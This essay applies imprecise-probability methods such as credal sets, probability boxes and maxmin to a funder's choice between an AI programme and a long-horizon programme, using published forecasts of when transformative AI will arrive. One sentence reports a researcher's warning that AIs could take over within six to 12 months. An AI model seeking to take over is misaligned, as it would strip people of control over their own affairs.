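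Unlike most forecasts, the scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, divided the real pace of progress on each measure by the pace in their scenario, so that 1 means on schedule, and estimated about 0.65 overall. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 0.7 to 0.9, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Running somewhat behind doesn't count heavily against the scenario, because it described its authors' most likely course of events and their median dates were later. Even this scenario was too cautious about revenue. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

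### How individual forecasts moved

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have published their forecasts for years, so anyone can follow the revisions. Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AI that matches top human experts at cognitive work. The last row of the table adds the AI Futures Project's April revision, which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

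| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025 both men moved their dates later, partly because progress was slower than in their scenario and partly because Lifland and his colleagues corrected their model. In 2026 they moved them earlier again as AI agents improved quickly at coding. A chart of repeated forecasts by a wider group shows much the same pattern. Dates generally got earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026.

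A larger jump came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of a METR report, from which they inferred that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. This suggests that their intervals were too narrow or their forecasts were biased in one direction, though METR's estimate was rough and one miss isn't enough to tell which.

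Forecasters with coherent probabilities expect to change their minds, so frequent revision is not itself a fault. But they cannot expect to change them in a particular direction, or they should have moved already. This limits how often large changes should happen. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, the average of their possible later forecasts, weighted by probability, must also be 10%. They can therefore expect at most a 20% chance of later raising the forecast to 50% or more, because a higher chance would put the average above 10%.

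In 2021 Lifland gave transformative AI slightly more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By December 2024 his median for AGI was 2032, which implies at least a 50% chance by 2036. If we treat the two milestones as the same, he should have thought in 2021 that the chance of later raising his estimate that much was about one in five at most. The change is surprising, but it isn't strong evidence that he forecast badly. The pattern of his revisions looks worse. His median moved earlier five times in succession between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests a bias toward late dates. He explained in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

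Most of this movement makes no difference to the funder. Every median in the table from January 2024 onwards falls before the end of 2039, so q was at least 0.5 throughout. A funder with linear returns who followed either man's forecasts would have kept the whole budget in the AI programme.

### Shifting and widening

If a forecaster's dates are consistently too late, the funder should move the whole distribution earlier. For example, the answers from the spring 2026 expert panel imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. If the panel's record showed that things happen nearly twice as fast as it expects, the 40% it gave for 2050, about 24 years away, would apply to 2039, about 13 years away. So q would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and the AI programme would overtake the long-horizon programme, by 5.2 to 4.8.

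That is a large correction, and the funder could easily make it twice. Todd and Steinhardt's machine learning researchers had already adjusted their methods after their early misses, so applying the old correction to their new forecasts would overcorrect.

Intervals that are too narrow should be corrected by widening the distribution around the same median. Suppose a forecaster's median is 20 years from now and their 80% interval runs from about 7 years to 60, a factor of three either side of the median. If the distribution is log-normal (a bell curve in the logarithm of the waiting time), q is about 0.31 and the long-horizon programme is the better choice. Widening the interval to a factor of nine, from about 2 years to 180, raises q to 0.40 and reverses the choice. Widening moves q towards one half but never past it, so it can change the decision for a forecaster whose median lies after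 2039, but not for Kokotajlo or Lifland.

It is hard to judge from a few forecasts how much to widen the intervals. The outcomes of three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his intervals. If those were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would capture three or fewer of the five outcomes about 26% of the time. Both of his misses were much too slow, which suggests that his forecasts were biased toward slow progress more than that his intervals were too narrow.

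Neither correction requires a credal set. A funder who is unsure how much to shift a forecast can average over several possible shifts, but if past forecasts concern a different kind of question, they are a poor guide to how to weight those shifts.

### From benchmarks to arrival dates

No one has yet scored a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, because it has not arrived. The available track records are for forecasts of test scores, revenue and similar quantities, mostly over one to three years. A funder who uses them to correct a forecast for 2039 has to assume that forecasters' skill or bias on those questions carries over to questions about transformative AI.

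The 2022 tournament provides one of the few pieces of evidence about this. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants who were more accurate on the short-run questions held different views about long-run risks such as human extinction. They did not, and every correlation was close to zero. The funder therefore cannot find a distinctive long-run view by picking out the best short-run forecasters. This does not show that short-run accuracy is useless for long-run questions, since the accurate and inaccurate forecasters might all be right or all be wrong about the long run.

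Forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress on benchmarks, but this bias may carry over only partly to their forecasts of transformative AI. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP and employment by now. These effects resemble transformative AI more closely than a mathematics score does.

Politics, geopolitics and culture may also have a growing influence on how AI develops, as Nardo (2026) expects in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, and nobody can forecast them by extending a trend line. Nardo reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, but its political and cultural predictions mostly failed, such as an internet that splits into separate ideological blocs. *AI 2027* likewise had China centralising its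 AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another.

The latest AI Futures Project forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so readers must account for that possibility themselves. Suppose such a forecast gives early arrival a probability of 0.8, and let s be the chance that a political slowdown pushes arrival past 2039. Then q = 0.8(1 − s), which is below the break-even probability if s is more than about 0.53. Kokotajlo's record on computing power and chatbots is very little help to the funder in estimating s.

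AI systems may eventually forecast better, but they do not yet avoid the difficulty. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of questions.

This is the best case for a set that the track record provides. In the expert panel example, q stays at 0.2 if none of the supposed lean carries over to arrival dates and rises to 0.4 if all of it does. A funder with no basis for weighting these possibilities has a range from 0.2 to 0.4, which contains 0.375. The case weakens if the funder can say even roughly how much carries over. If it is at most half, q is no more than about 0.3, and the long-horizon programme is the better choice across the whole range.

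### Whether success elsewhere supports a precise guess

Lewis (2023) would tell the funder to estimate the carry-over and act on that estimate. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, he discusses the remote consequences of charitable giving, where he thinks people can still make useful precise guesses. His evidence comes from geopolitical forecasting and uses the Brier score, which measures a forecast's squared distance from what happened. His version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so a perfect forecast scores 0 and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

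In December 2017 Lewis forecast whether another EU country would, before 2019, schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone. He knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries and gave it 10%. None did, so he scored 0.02. A more cautious person might have held a range of probabilities reaching above one half, and could not then have said that an even-money bet against a referendum was worth taking. Across all his questions Lewis scored about 0.23, while the median forecaster scored about 0.32 on the same questions. He infers that people who keep to wide ranges regularly pass up good bets.

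Lewis expects the objection that such questions, unlike questions about the far future, have base rates. He answers that base rates soon stop helping even in ordinary forecasting. In 2019, a forecaster could look up how often White House staff leave. But when the press reported that the chief of staff was on shaky ground, the forecaster couldn't use those figures to decide whether to go from 10% to 11% or to 67%. People make such judgments constantly and still beat chance, so Lewis thinks harder questions differ from these only in degree.

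DiGiovanni replies in *Should you go with your best guess?* that an imprecise forecast is not a random one, so beating chance does not show that precise forecasts beat imprecise ones. He allows that Lewis may have a better argument in mind, that a superforecaster who gave a wide range instead of a precise forecast would throw away real information. But applying that argument to an unfamiliar subject requires a view about how well forecasting skill transfers to it. He thinks this view should itself be highly imprecise for the far future, since nobody has direct evidence of calibration there.

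He also argues that decisions usually depend on several uncertain quantities, so moderate imprecision in each can produce severe imprecision in the result. If early arrival required three steps, and the funder gave each a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 given the earlier steps, q would range from about 0.22 to 0.51.

The precision that a track record supports depends on the forecaster. Lewis reports in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that rounding superforecasters' estimates to the nearest 0.1 measurably worsens their scores, while rounding to the nearest 0.05 does not. He suspects that the finer rounding also worsens scores, but by too little for the studies to detect. DiGiovanni accepts whatever precision the evidence supports in a given field, but asks what justifies the same precision in other fields.

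The record on AI is mixed enough to favour DiGiovanni somewhat. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that assumed no change. A forecaster who gave AI the superforecasters' 2.3% chance of reaching Olympiad gold by 2025 would score about 1.91, far worse than the 0.5 for answering 50%. One badly missed question hardly shows that precise forecasts of AI are worthless, and the survey respondents who expected 40% on FrontierMath clearly knew something. But a funder whose decision changes between q = 0.35 and q = 0.40 needs forecasts that do more than beat chance.

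### Scoring a range

Another objection to sets, which applies whatever the forecasters' track record, concerns scoring. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes q is 0.4 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.4 and 0.50 for reporting 0.5. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no score consisting of a single real number can be strictly proper for forecasts given as ranges.

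The funder's range from 0.3 to 0.5 shows what goes wrong. Each row of the table uses a different way to score it.

| Forecast | Penalty if arrival is early | Penalty if arrival is late |
|---|---|---|
| Range, scored by its best member | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Range, scored by the average of its endpoints' penalties | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Range, scored by its worst member | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Precise forecast of 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

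Scoring a range by its best member gives forecasters an incentive to be vague. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.4 expects a penalty of about 0.31 for reporting the range, compared with 0.48 for honestly reporting 0.4, and a range from 0 to 1 would never be penalized. Under either of the other methods, the precise forecast of 0.4 scores better than the range whether arrival is early or late.

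Every such method has this problem, because it gives the range two penalties, one for each outcome. Either some precise forecast has penalties at least as low in both cases, or some precise forecaster would expect a lower penalty from reporting the range than from reporting their own probability. Schoenfield (2017) concludes in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* that, given some plausible conditions on how to measure accuracy, anyone who thinks rational belief aims only at accuracy must deny that evidence can ever require an imprecise belief.

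The argument relies on several assumptions, and defenders of sets disagree about which to give up. The philosopher James Joyce would relax the assumption that a single number can measure accuracy, and Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane themselves construct a strictly proper score for ranges that uses a ranked list of numbers, with later numbers breaking ties between earlier ones. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, keep the single number but reject the requirement that a person with a rational belief must expect it to be strictly more accurate than every rival. They would allow ties. DiGiovanni's position is roughly to accept Schoenfield's conditional but deny that accuracy is all that matters. He says that beliefs should also avoid arbitrary choices, and that one cannot show that precise beliefs "perform better" without already assuming some precise beliefs by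 which to judge performance.

The result is of limited help even to a funder who accepts every assumption, because it does not identify which precise forecast to adopt. If the range gets the score of its worst member, every precise value strictly between 0.3 and 0.5 beats it in both outcomes. Those values include 0.35, which favours the long-horizon programme, and 0.45, which favours the AI programme. Averaging the endpoints' penalties instead narrows the choice to values near 0.4, but only because it weights the endpoints equally, which the funder had no reason to do.

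## How to build the set

A funder who wants to use a credal set has to decide which distributions go into it. They can start from a list of other people's forecasts, a pair of bounding curves, a single trusted forecast, a model with uncertain inputs, or a tally of the evidence for and against. In the running example, all of these methods except the model can easily give the same range for q, but the resulting sets contain very different distributions.

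### Named forecasts and their mixtures

The most direct method is to pick some forecasters and admit their distributions together with every weighted average of them. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that forecaster i gives to arrival by year t, the set contains every curve of the form

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t),

where each weight is zero or more and the weights sum to 1.

Three forecasts from 2026 give the range for the running example, one from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and two from Ord's Forethought essay.

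| Forecast | Published figure | q |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 80% that AGI exists before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 |
| Ord | Median of 2038 | About 0.5 |
| Kokotajlo, spring | 76% by January 2037 | About 0.8 |

Kokotajlo's q needs some rounding because his 90th percentile is later than 2050, which puts q somewhere between 0.76 and 0.9. With all the mixtures included, q can take any value from 0.2 to 0.8.

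The three forecasts use different thresholds, but putting them on one definition might not narrow the range. Matching top experts, as Kokotajlo requires, is harder than beating the panel's 90th-percentile professionals, so he would presumably give the panel's level of ability an even higher probability by 2039. His number may be too high, though, because the AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that its earlier forecasts had not made clear whether they allowed for a deliberate slowdown, and that some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none.

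Newer forecasts mostly give earlier dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's November report, including Patel's new expectation of superintelligence by 2030 and alignment researcher Paul Christiano's warning that AIs could take over within six to 12 months. Forecasts like these might raise the upper end of the range to 0.9 or more. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation, which Patel reported later that month, falls inside the existing range. The example keeps 0.8 because a higher upper end would still leave the comparison between the two programmes unsettled. The lower end matters more, and it comes from a survey that closed in May, so 0.2 is out of date if the panel's experts have since changed their forecasts as much as some other forecasters have.

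Adding mixtures of the named forecasts to the set doesn't change any option's lower or upper expectation. An option's expected value under a mixture is the same weighted average of its expected values under the named forecasts, so the lowest and highest values always occur at one of those forecasts. But a mixture can favour an option that none of the named forecasts favours. Suppose a third programme does 5.5 units of good whatever the date. At q = 0.2 the long-horizon programme beats it with 6.4, and at 0.5 and 0.8 the AI programme beats it with 6 and 8.4, so none of the three forecasters would choose it. Under a mixture with q = 0.375, the other two programmes are worth only 5 each, so the third is best. Some writers include the mixtures by definition. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), for example, defines a credal set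 as convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

This method lets anyone trace each end of the range to a published forecast. Its weakness is that the forecasters may share a mistake, and no weighted average of their views will produce a view they all overlooked.

### Bounds on the cumulative curve

A funder may not want to rely on particular people but may still be able to say, for each year, that the chance of arrival by then is at least this and at most that. These limits form two curves, L(t) and U(t), and the set contains every distribution whose cumulative probability stays between them:

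L(t) ≤ F(t) ≤ U(t) for every year t.

Engineers call this a probability box. If the panel's curve is the lower bound and Kokotajlo's the upper one, the box runs from 0.2 to 0.8 at the end of 2039, and from 0.4 to a little under 0.9 in 2050.

A box contains infinitely many distributions, but there is a shortcut for payoffs that only fall, or only rise, as the date gets later. Let v(t) be an option's payoff if AI arrives in year t. Its expected value is

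v(never) + the sum over all years of [v(t) − v(t + 1)] × F(t),

where "never" follows the last year. If the payoff never rises with the date, every difference in square brackets is zero or positive, so lowering the cumulative curve anywhere can only lower the expected value. The lower expectation therefore comes from L and the upper expectation from U. For a payoff that never falls, the two curves change places.

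The AI programme's payoff is 10 for an arrival up to 2039 and 2 for a later one, so the formula reduces to 2 + 8F(2039), which ranges from 3.6 to 8.4. The long-horizon programme's payoff rises with the arrival date, so Kokotajlo's early curve gives its lower expectation, 1.6, and the panel's late curve gives its upper expectation, 6.4. The shortcut also works with more than two periods. If the AI programme's payoff were 5 for an arrival between 2040 and 2050, its expected value would be 2 + 5F(2039) + 3F(2050), which is 4.2 on the panel's curve and about 8.7 on Kokotajlo's.

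The shortcut fails for payoffs that rise and then fall. These payoffs also show a flaw in boxes, which can include curves that nobody believes. Suppose a training scheme is worth 10 if AI arrives from 2037 to 2039, while its graduates are in the right jobs, and nothing otherwise. Kokotajlo's forecast leaves only 24% for all dates after January 2037, and the panel's gives only 20% to all dates up to the end of 2039. The scheme is therefore worth at most 2.4 under either forecast or any mixture of them. But the box also contains a curve that follows the panel's until January 2037 and then rises to Kokotajlo's by the end of 2039. This curve puts at least 0.76 − 0.2 = 0.56 on those three years, which makes the scheme worth at least 5.6. A funder considering such a grant should use the list of forecasts, or add a limit on how much probability can fall in a short period.

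### A central forecast and a weight for doubt

A funder who finds one forecast much the most sensible, but doesn't fully trust it, can mix it with an arbitrary one. If p is the central forecast and ε (epsilon) is a weight between 0 and 1, the set contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)p + εr,

where r can be any distribution at all. If the central forecast gives early arrival a probability of q₀, the lowest value of q is (1 − ε)q₀, when r rules out early arrival, and the highest is (1 − ε)q₀ + ε, when r makes it certain. The width of the range is always ε.

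With Ord's 0.5 in the centre and ε = 0.6, the lowest value is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the highest is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the same range as before. The lower and upper expectations are also easy to compute, because the arbitrary part contributes an option's worst payoff to the lower expectation and its best payoff to the upper one. For the AI programme they are 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 and 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.4.

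A weight of 0.6 reproduces the range, but nothing in Ord's forecast supports choosing it. The method is more useful for finding how much doubt would call a decision into question. Starting from Ord's 0.5, the lower end drops below the break-even probability of 0.375 once ε exceeds 0.25. Starting from Kokotajlo's 0.8, it does so once ε exceeds about 0.53. For the panel's 0.2, the upper end rises above break-even once ε exceeds about 0.22. So a funder who follows Kokotajlo can have roughly twice as much doubt as one who follows Ord before the choice of programme is in question.

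The arbitrary forecast can be anything, which makes the set even more permissive than a probability box. For example, one member puts at least 60% probability on 2071 alone. The range for 2039 agrees with the named forecasts, but ranges for other dates may not. Ord gives about a 10% chance of arrival by 2029, so with ε = 0.6 the range for that date runs from 4% to 64%.

### Ranges for a model's inputs

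Some forecasts come from a model, and then the funder can vary its inputs. The AI Futures Project's August update includes a model simple enough to work by hand. It forecasts the "automated coder", which the project defined in April as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model's main quantity is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the gain from AI is uplift minus one, and the model assumes that this gain grows exponentially. If uplift is now u, the automated coder requires an uplift of A, and the gain doubles every d months, the wait in months is

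d × log₂[(A − 1)/(u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

Kokotajlo's inputs are compromises between sources that disagree. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees gave answers averaging 4. Their earlier answers had been around 1.25, and after a correction for an unusually strong new model, the rise implies a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The employees may well exaggerate, but the project's forecasters point out that this would distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration had grown. Kokotajlo uses five months,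 partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think the gain is growing more slowly.

The table keeps the required uplift at 20. The doubling time of eight months is only illustrative.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Wait for the automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 34 months |
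| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 53 months |

The required uplift matters much less. Using the median of 32 from the project's full model instead of 20 would add less than four months to the central estimate. Varying the inputs in a table like this is useful because it shows which measurements are most worth improving, in this case the present uplift and its growth rate.

Counted from August 2026, the last two rows give May 2027 and January 2031. Automated coding comes before transformative AI, so the funder has to add the time between them. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's site, Lifland explains that the most important input for this period is how quickly AIs improve at "research taste", or judging which research is worth doing. Replacing Kokotajlo's value with Lifland's lengthens the time between automated coding and superintelligence from one year to 1.75 years.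 Even the slowest row then reaches superintelligence in late 2032.

The wait for automated coding varies almost sixfold, yet every row implies early arrival and a q close to 1. The resulting set excludes the views of both Ord and the expert panel because it varies the inputs while holding the model fixed, which gives no reason to think those views are wrong. The gain might stop growing exponentially, or a high uplift might not mean what the model assumes. One reader of the AI Futures Project's update objected that a speed-up for human coders does not show that AI can work without them. Another commenter answered that AI will take over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair measure of how close it is to doing all the work. No choice of u, d or A can represent this dispute, because it is about the form of the model.

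The forecasters adjust their models' outputs to allow for such errors. Lifland's previous model put a similar milestone at December 2028, but he chose 2030, which now looks better to him. He again chooses a later date than his model's, though the gap is smaller. His colleague Brendan Halstead thinks the full model's probabilities of an automated coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, are too confident, and lowers them to 60% and 80%. This is roughly equivalent to giving 11% to 14% weight to a forecast of no automated coder before 2035 and the rest to the model.

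A funder can make this correction without committing to a precise weight. If the model's q is about 1 and the chance that it is badly wrong is between zero and ε, q could be as low as 1 − ε. That lower bound assumes the worst case, in which late arrival is certain if the model fails. The choice of programme stays settled unless ε is above 0.625. Someone who gets a range of 0.2 to 0.8 from other forecasts must therefore think that the model has a good chance of failing, and should be able to explain how it could fail.

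### Belief and plausibility

Forecasters could also report how much they don't know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends a method that separates the evidence for a claim from the evidence against it. He illustrates it with a six-sided die on which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. What Lohn calls the belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one face is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because only two faces are known to be blank. The difference between the two, 3/6, represents the person's ignorance. If asked for a probability, the person might reasonably say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces they have seen.

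Lohn writes such a state as three numbers that sum to 1, for the evidence in favour, the evidence against and ignorance. The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. For early arrival, [0.2, 0.2, 0.6] gives a belief of 0.2 and a plausibility of 0.8, so if the funder treats these as limits on q, q again lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Lohn discounts an expert's forecast by multiplying both kinds of evidence by the expert's reliability and counting the rest as ignorance. If Ord's forecast is [0.5, 0.5, 0] and the funder considers it 40% reliable, the result is [0.2, 0.2, 0.6]. In this case, discounting is the same as mixing in an arbitrary forecast with ε = 0.6.

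It is most useful for questioning forecasters. Lohn calculates a probability from the evidence alone, as the share in favour, so [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 0.25. The first describes someone with a good deal of evidence, most of it against the claim, and the second describes someone who knows almost nothing. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. Kokotajlo and Ord have published probabilities, so a funder would have to ask them the two extra questions.

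Combining several people's answers is harder. Suppose we read the panel as [0.2, 0.8, 0] and Kokotajlo as [0.8, 0.2, 0]. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for agreement on early arrival, 0.16 for agreement on late arrival, and 0.68 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. If we instead read the forecasts as [0.2, 0, 0.8] and [0.8, 0, 0.2], neither contains evidence against early arrival, so there is no conflict and both rules give the same result.

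| Reading of the forecasts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is evidence against early arrival | Dempster's | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The remainder is evidence against early arrival | Yager's | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 0.84 | 1 |

The same two published numbers can therefore produce a precise probability of one half, a range wider than the gap between them, or near certainty of early arrival. In the last case, the belief in early arrival is higher than either forecaster's probability. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility may no longer be lower and upper bounds on a probability once people combine conflicting evidence.

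Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which AI forecasters mostly do not. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which raises each expert's numbers to a power, with the powers summing to 1, and then multiplies the results. With equal powers, the first reading gives [0.5, 0.5, 0] again, so the disagreement disappears. Lohn concedes that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. He also thinks people may be worse at judging the strength of evidence than at giving probabilities, which they have practised more. The method seems worth using for a funder who wants to question one forecaster at a time, but not for combining forecasts that already disagree.

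### Whom to leave out

Before debating which forecasts to include, the funder can remove each one in turn and see what changes. Without Ord, the range is still 0.2 to 0.8. Without Kokotajlo, it is 0.2 to 0.5, which still contains the break-even probability. But without the panel, it is 0.5 to 0.8, and the AI programme is better across the whole range. The choice is unsettled only if the panel's survey is included, so the funder should spend most of the available time on whether the panel's 0.2 is a fair estimate for transformative AI.

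A forecast can reasonably be dropped if its threshold is too far from transformative AI, as Legg's "minimal AGI" is, or if it is too old. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, but they gave it before three years of rapid progress. Lack of expertise is a weaker reason than it seems, since nobody has a track record on AGI itself. The same work notes that changing the framing of a question can change the answers substantially, and that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. A funder who admits only AI specialists may therefore be selecting for early dates. It is best to write down the rule for dropping forecasts before working out which end of the range it will move.

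Refusing to exclude anyone also has a drawback. Suppose a third programme is worth 3.5 whatever the date. With q between 0.2 and 0.8, the AI programme is always worth at least 3.6, so the funder can rank it above the third. If the funder admits a sceptic with q = 0.05, the AI programme may be worth only 2.4, and that ranking no longer holds. If the set contains every value from 0 to 1, the AI programme can be worth anything from 2 to 10 and the long-horizon programme anything from 0 to 8. These ranges follow from the original payoff table alone, so the funder has learned nothing from the forecasts.

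### Arbitrary edges

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces imprecise probability with an objection to false precision. If someone's probability for severe warming is 0.75, why not 0.75001? As DiGiovanni recognises, one could ask the same about the endpoints of a credal set. A range that starts at exactly 0.2 includes 0.2 but rules out 0.199, and no evidence about AI supports such a sharp distinction.

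One reply is that the edges need not describe the funder's opinion exactly. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is a standard work on the subject, suggested that most such models are incomplete descriptions of a person's beliefs. On this reading, a lower edge of 0.2 means the funder is prepared to rule out anything below 0.2, and might also rule out 0.21 after more thought. The edge is then a more modest claim, but somebody still had to choose the number, and the choice may affect the decision.

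How much the exact edges matter depends on how the funder uses the set. If the funder asks only whether all the members rank the two programmes the same way, the exact lower edge matters only near 0.375. A rule based on the lowest expected value is more sensitive. Moving the lower edge from 0.2 to 0.15 reduces the AI programme's lowest expected value from 3.6 to 3.2, and further changes have a proportional effect. A funder who uses this rule has to argue about the most extreme acceptable estimate instead of the best one, and there is usually less evidence about the extreme.

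The edges are also easier to justify under some methods than others. The panel's 0.2 and Kokotajlo's 0.8 are at least someone's considered forecasts, and the uplift of 1.2 is based on METR's study, but the weight ε = 0.6 has no such source. However, a comparison can be easier to defend than an edge. A funder who starts from Ord's forecast can call the choice between the programmes unsettled if the right weight for doubt is more than 0.25, without having to show that it is 0.6 rather than 0.5 or 0.7. Many people could say with some confidence whether their weight is above 0.25, though anyone whose doubt is close to that will still find the edge arbitrary.

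## Choosing by the lowest expected value: maxmin

When q can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, which programme is better depends on which member of the funder's set is used, but the funder still has to allocate the budget. The simplest rule for doing so is maxmin expected utility, also called gamma-maximin. The funder finds each possible allocation's lower expectation, which is its smallest expected value across the set, and picks the allocation whose lower expectation is highest.

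If the whole budget had to go to one programme, the funder would choose the AI programme. Its lower expectation is 3.6, at q = 0.2, while the long-horizon programme's is 1.6, at q = 0.8. But the funder can do better by dividing the money between them.

### Why the budget divides evenly

Suppose the AI programme gets a share x of the budget. If arrival is early, the budget does 10x units of good. If arrival is late, the AI programme contributes 2x and the long-horizon programme 8(1 − x), for a total of 8 − 6x. The expected value, as before, is 8 − 8q + x(16q − 6).

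If x is above one half, the budget does more good when arrival is early, so the worst forecast is q = 0.2. The expected value is then 6.4 − 2.8x, which the funder can raise by reducing x. If x is below one half, the budget does more good when arrival is late, so the worst forecast is q = 0.8. The expected value is then 1.6 + 6.8x, which the funder can raise by increasing x. The best share is therefore one half, where the budget does 5 units of good whether arrival is early or late, so its expected value is 5 for any q.

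| AI programme's share | At q = 0.2 | At q = 0.375 | At q = 0.8 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 5.7 | 5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 75% | 4.3 | 5 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| 100% | 3.6 | 5 | 8.4 | 3.6 |

A funder certain that q = 0.5 would put everything into the AI programme and expect 6, which is 1 more than they would expect from the even split. The difference is much smaller when returns diminish. If each programme's yield grows with the square root of its share, the maxmin split is still even and is worth about 7.07, whereas a funder certain that q = 0.5 could expect at most 7.21.

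Any range with the break-even probability of 0.375 inside it gives the same even split. Let the range run from a to b. When x is above one half, raising it changes the lower expectation at a rate of 16a − 6, which is negative if a is below 0.375. When x is below one half, the rate is 16b − 6, which is positive if b is above 0.375, so the lower expectation is highest at one half. A funder whose range runs from 0.37 to 0.38 therefore divides the money exactly as a funder with no forecasts, whose range runs from 0 to 1.

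The forecasts determine only whether to hedge, and the payoffs then determine the shares. Oddly, this means that making a programme more effective can reduce its share. If the long-horizon programme did 12 units of good after a late arrival instead of 8, it would need less money to balance the two outcomes. They would balance at x = 0.6, so the funder would give it 40% of the budget instead of 50%.

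With linear returns, the allocation can also jump. If the lower end of the range rises from 0.37 to 0.38, the whole budget moves to the AI programme, even though the move raises the lower expectation only from 5 to 5.04. With square-root returns, the same change would raise the AI programme's share from 50% to about 51%.

A funder who cannot divide the money has to justify the ends of the range more carefully. Maxmin then favours the AI programme if 2 + 8a is more than 8 − 8b, that is, if a + b is more than 0.75. With a range from 0.1 to 0.6, it would favour the long-horizon programme, whose lowest expected value is 3.2, compared with 2.8 for the AI programme.

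### The axioms behind the rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal version 1989), worked out what conditions a person's preferences must meet for the rule to describe them. The preferences are between acts, each of which assigns a result to every possible state of the world. An allocation of the budget is an act with one result for early arrival and another for late arrival. An equal mixture of two acts gives, in each state, an even chance of either act's result. If returns are linear, an equal mixture of two allocations has the same expected value as spending half the budget according to each.

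Three of their axioms are standard in decision theory:

- The funder can rank any two allocations, and the rankings are transitive.
- An allocation that does at least as much good as another in both outcomes never ranks below it.
- If the funder prefers one allocation to a second and the second to a third, mixing a small enough chance of the third into the first still leaves it better than the second, and mixing a small enough chance of the first into the third still leaves it worse.

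Maxmin requires the funder to have a complete ranking of the programmes, even if the funder has no opinion about which is really better. This is a substantial demand on someone who adopted a set of probabilities in order to suspend judgement.

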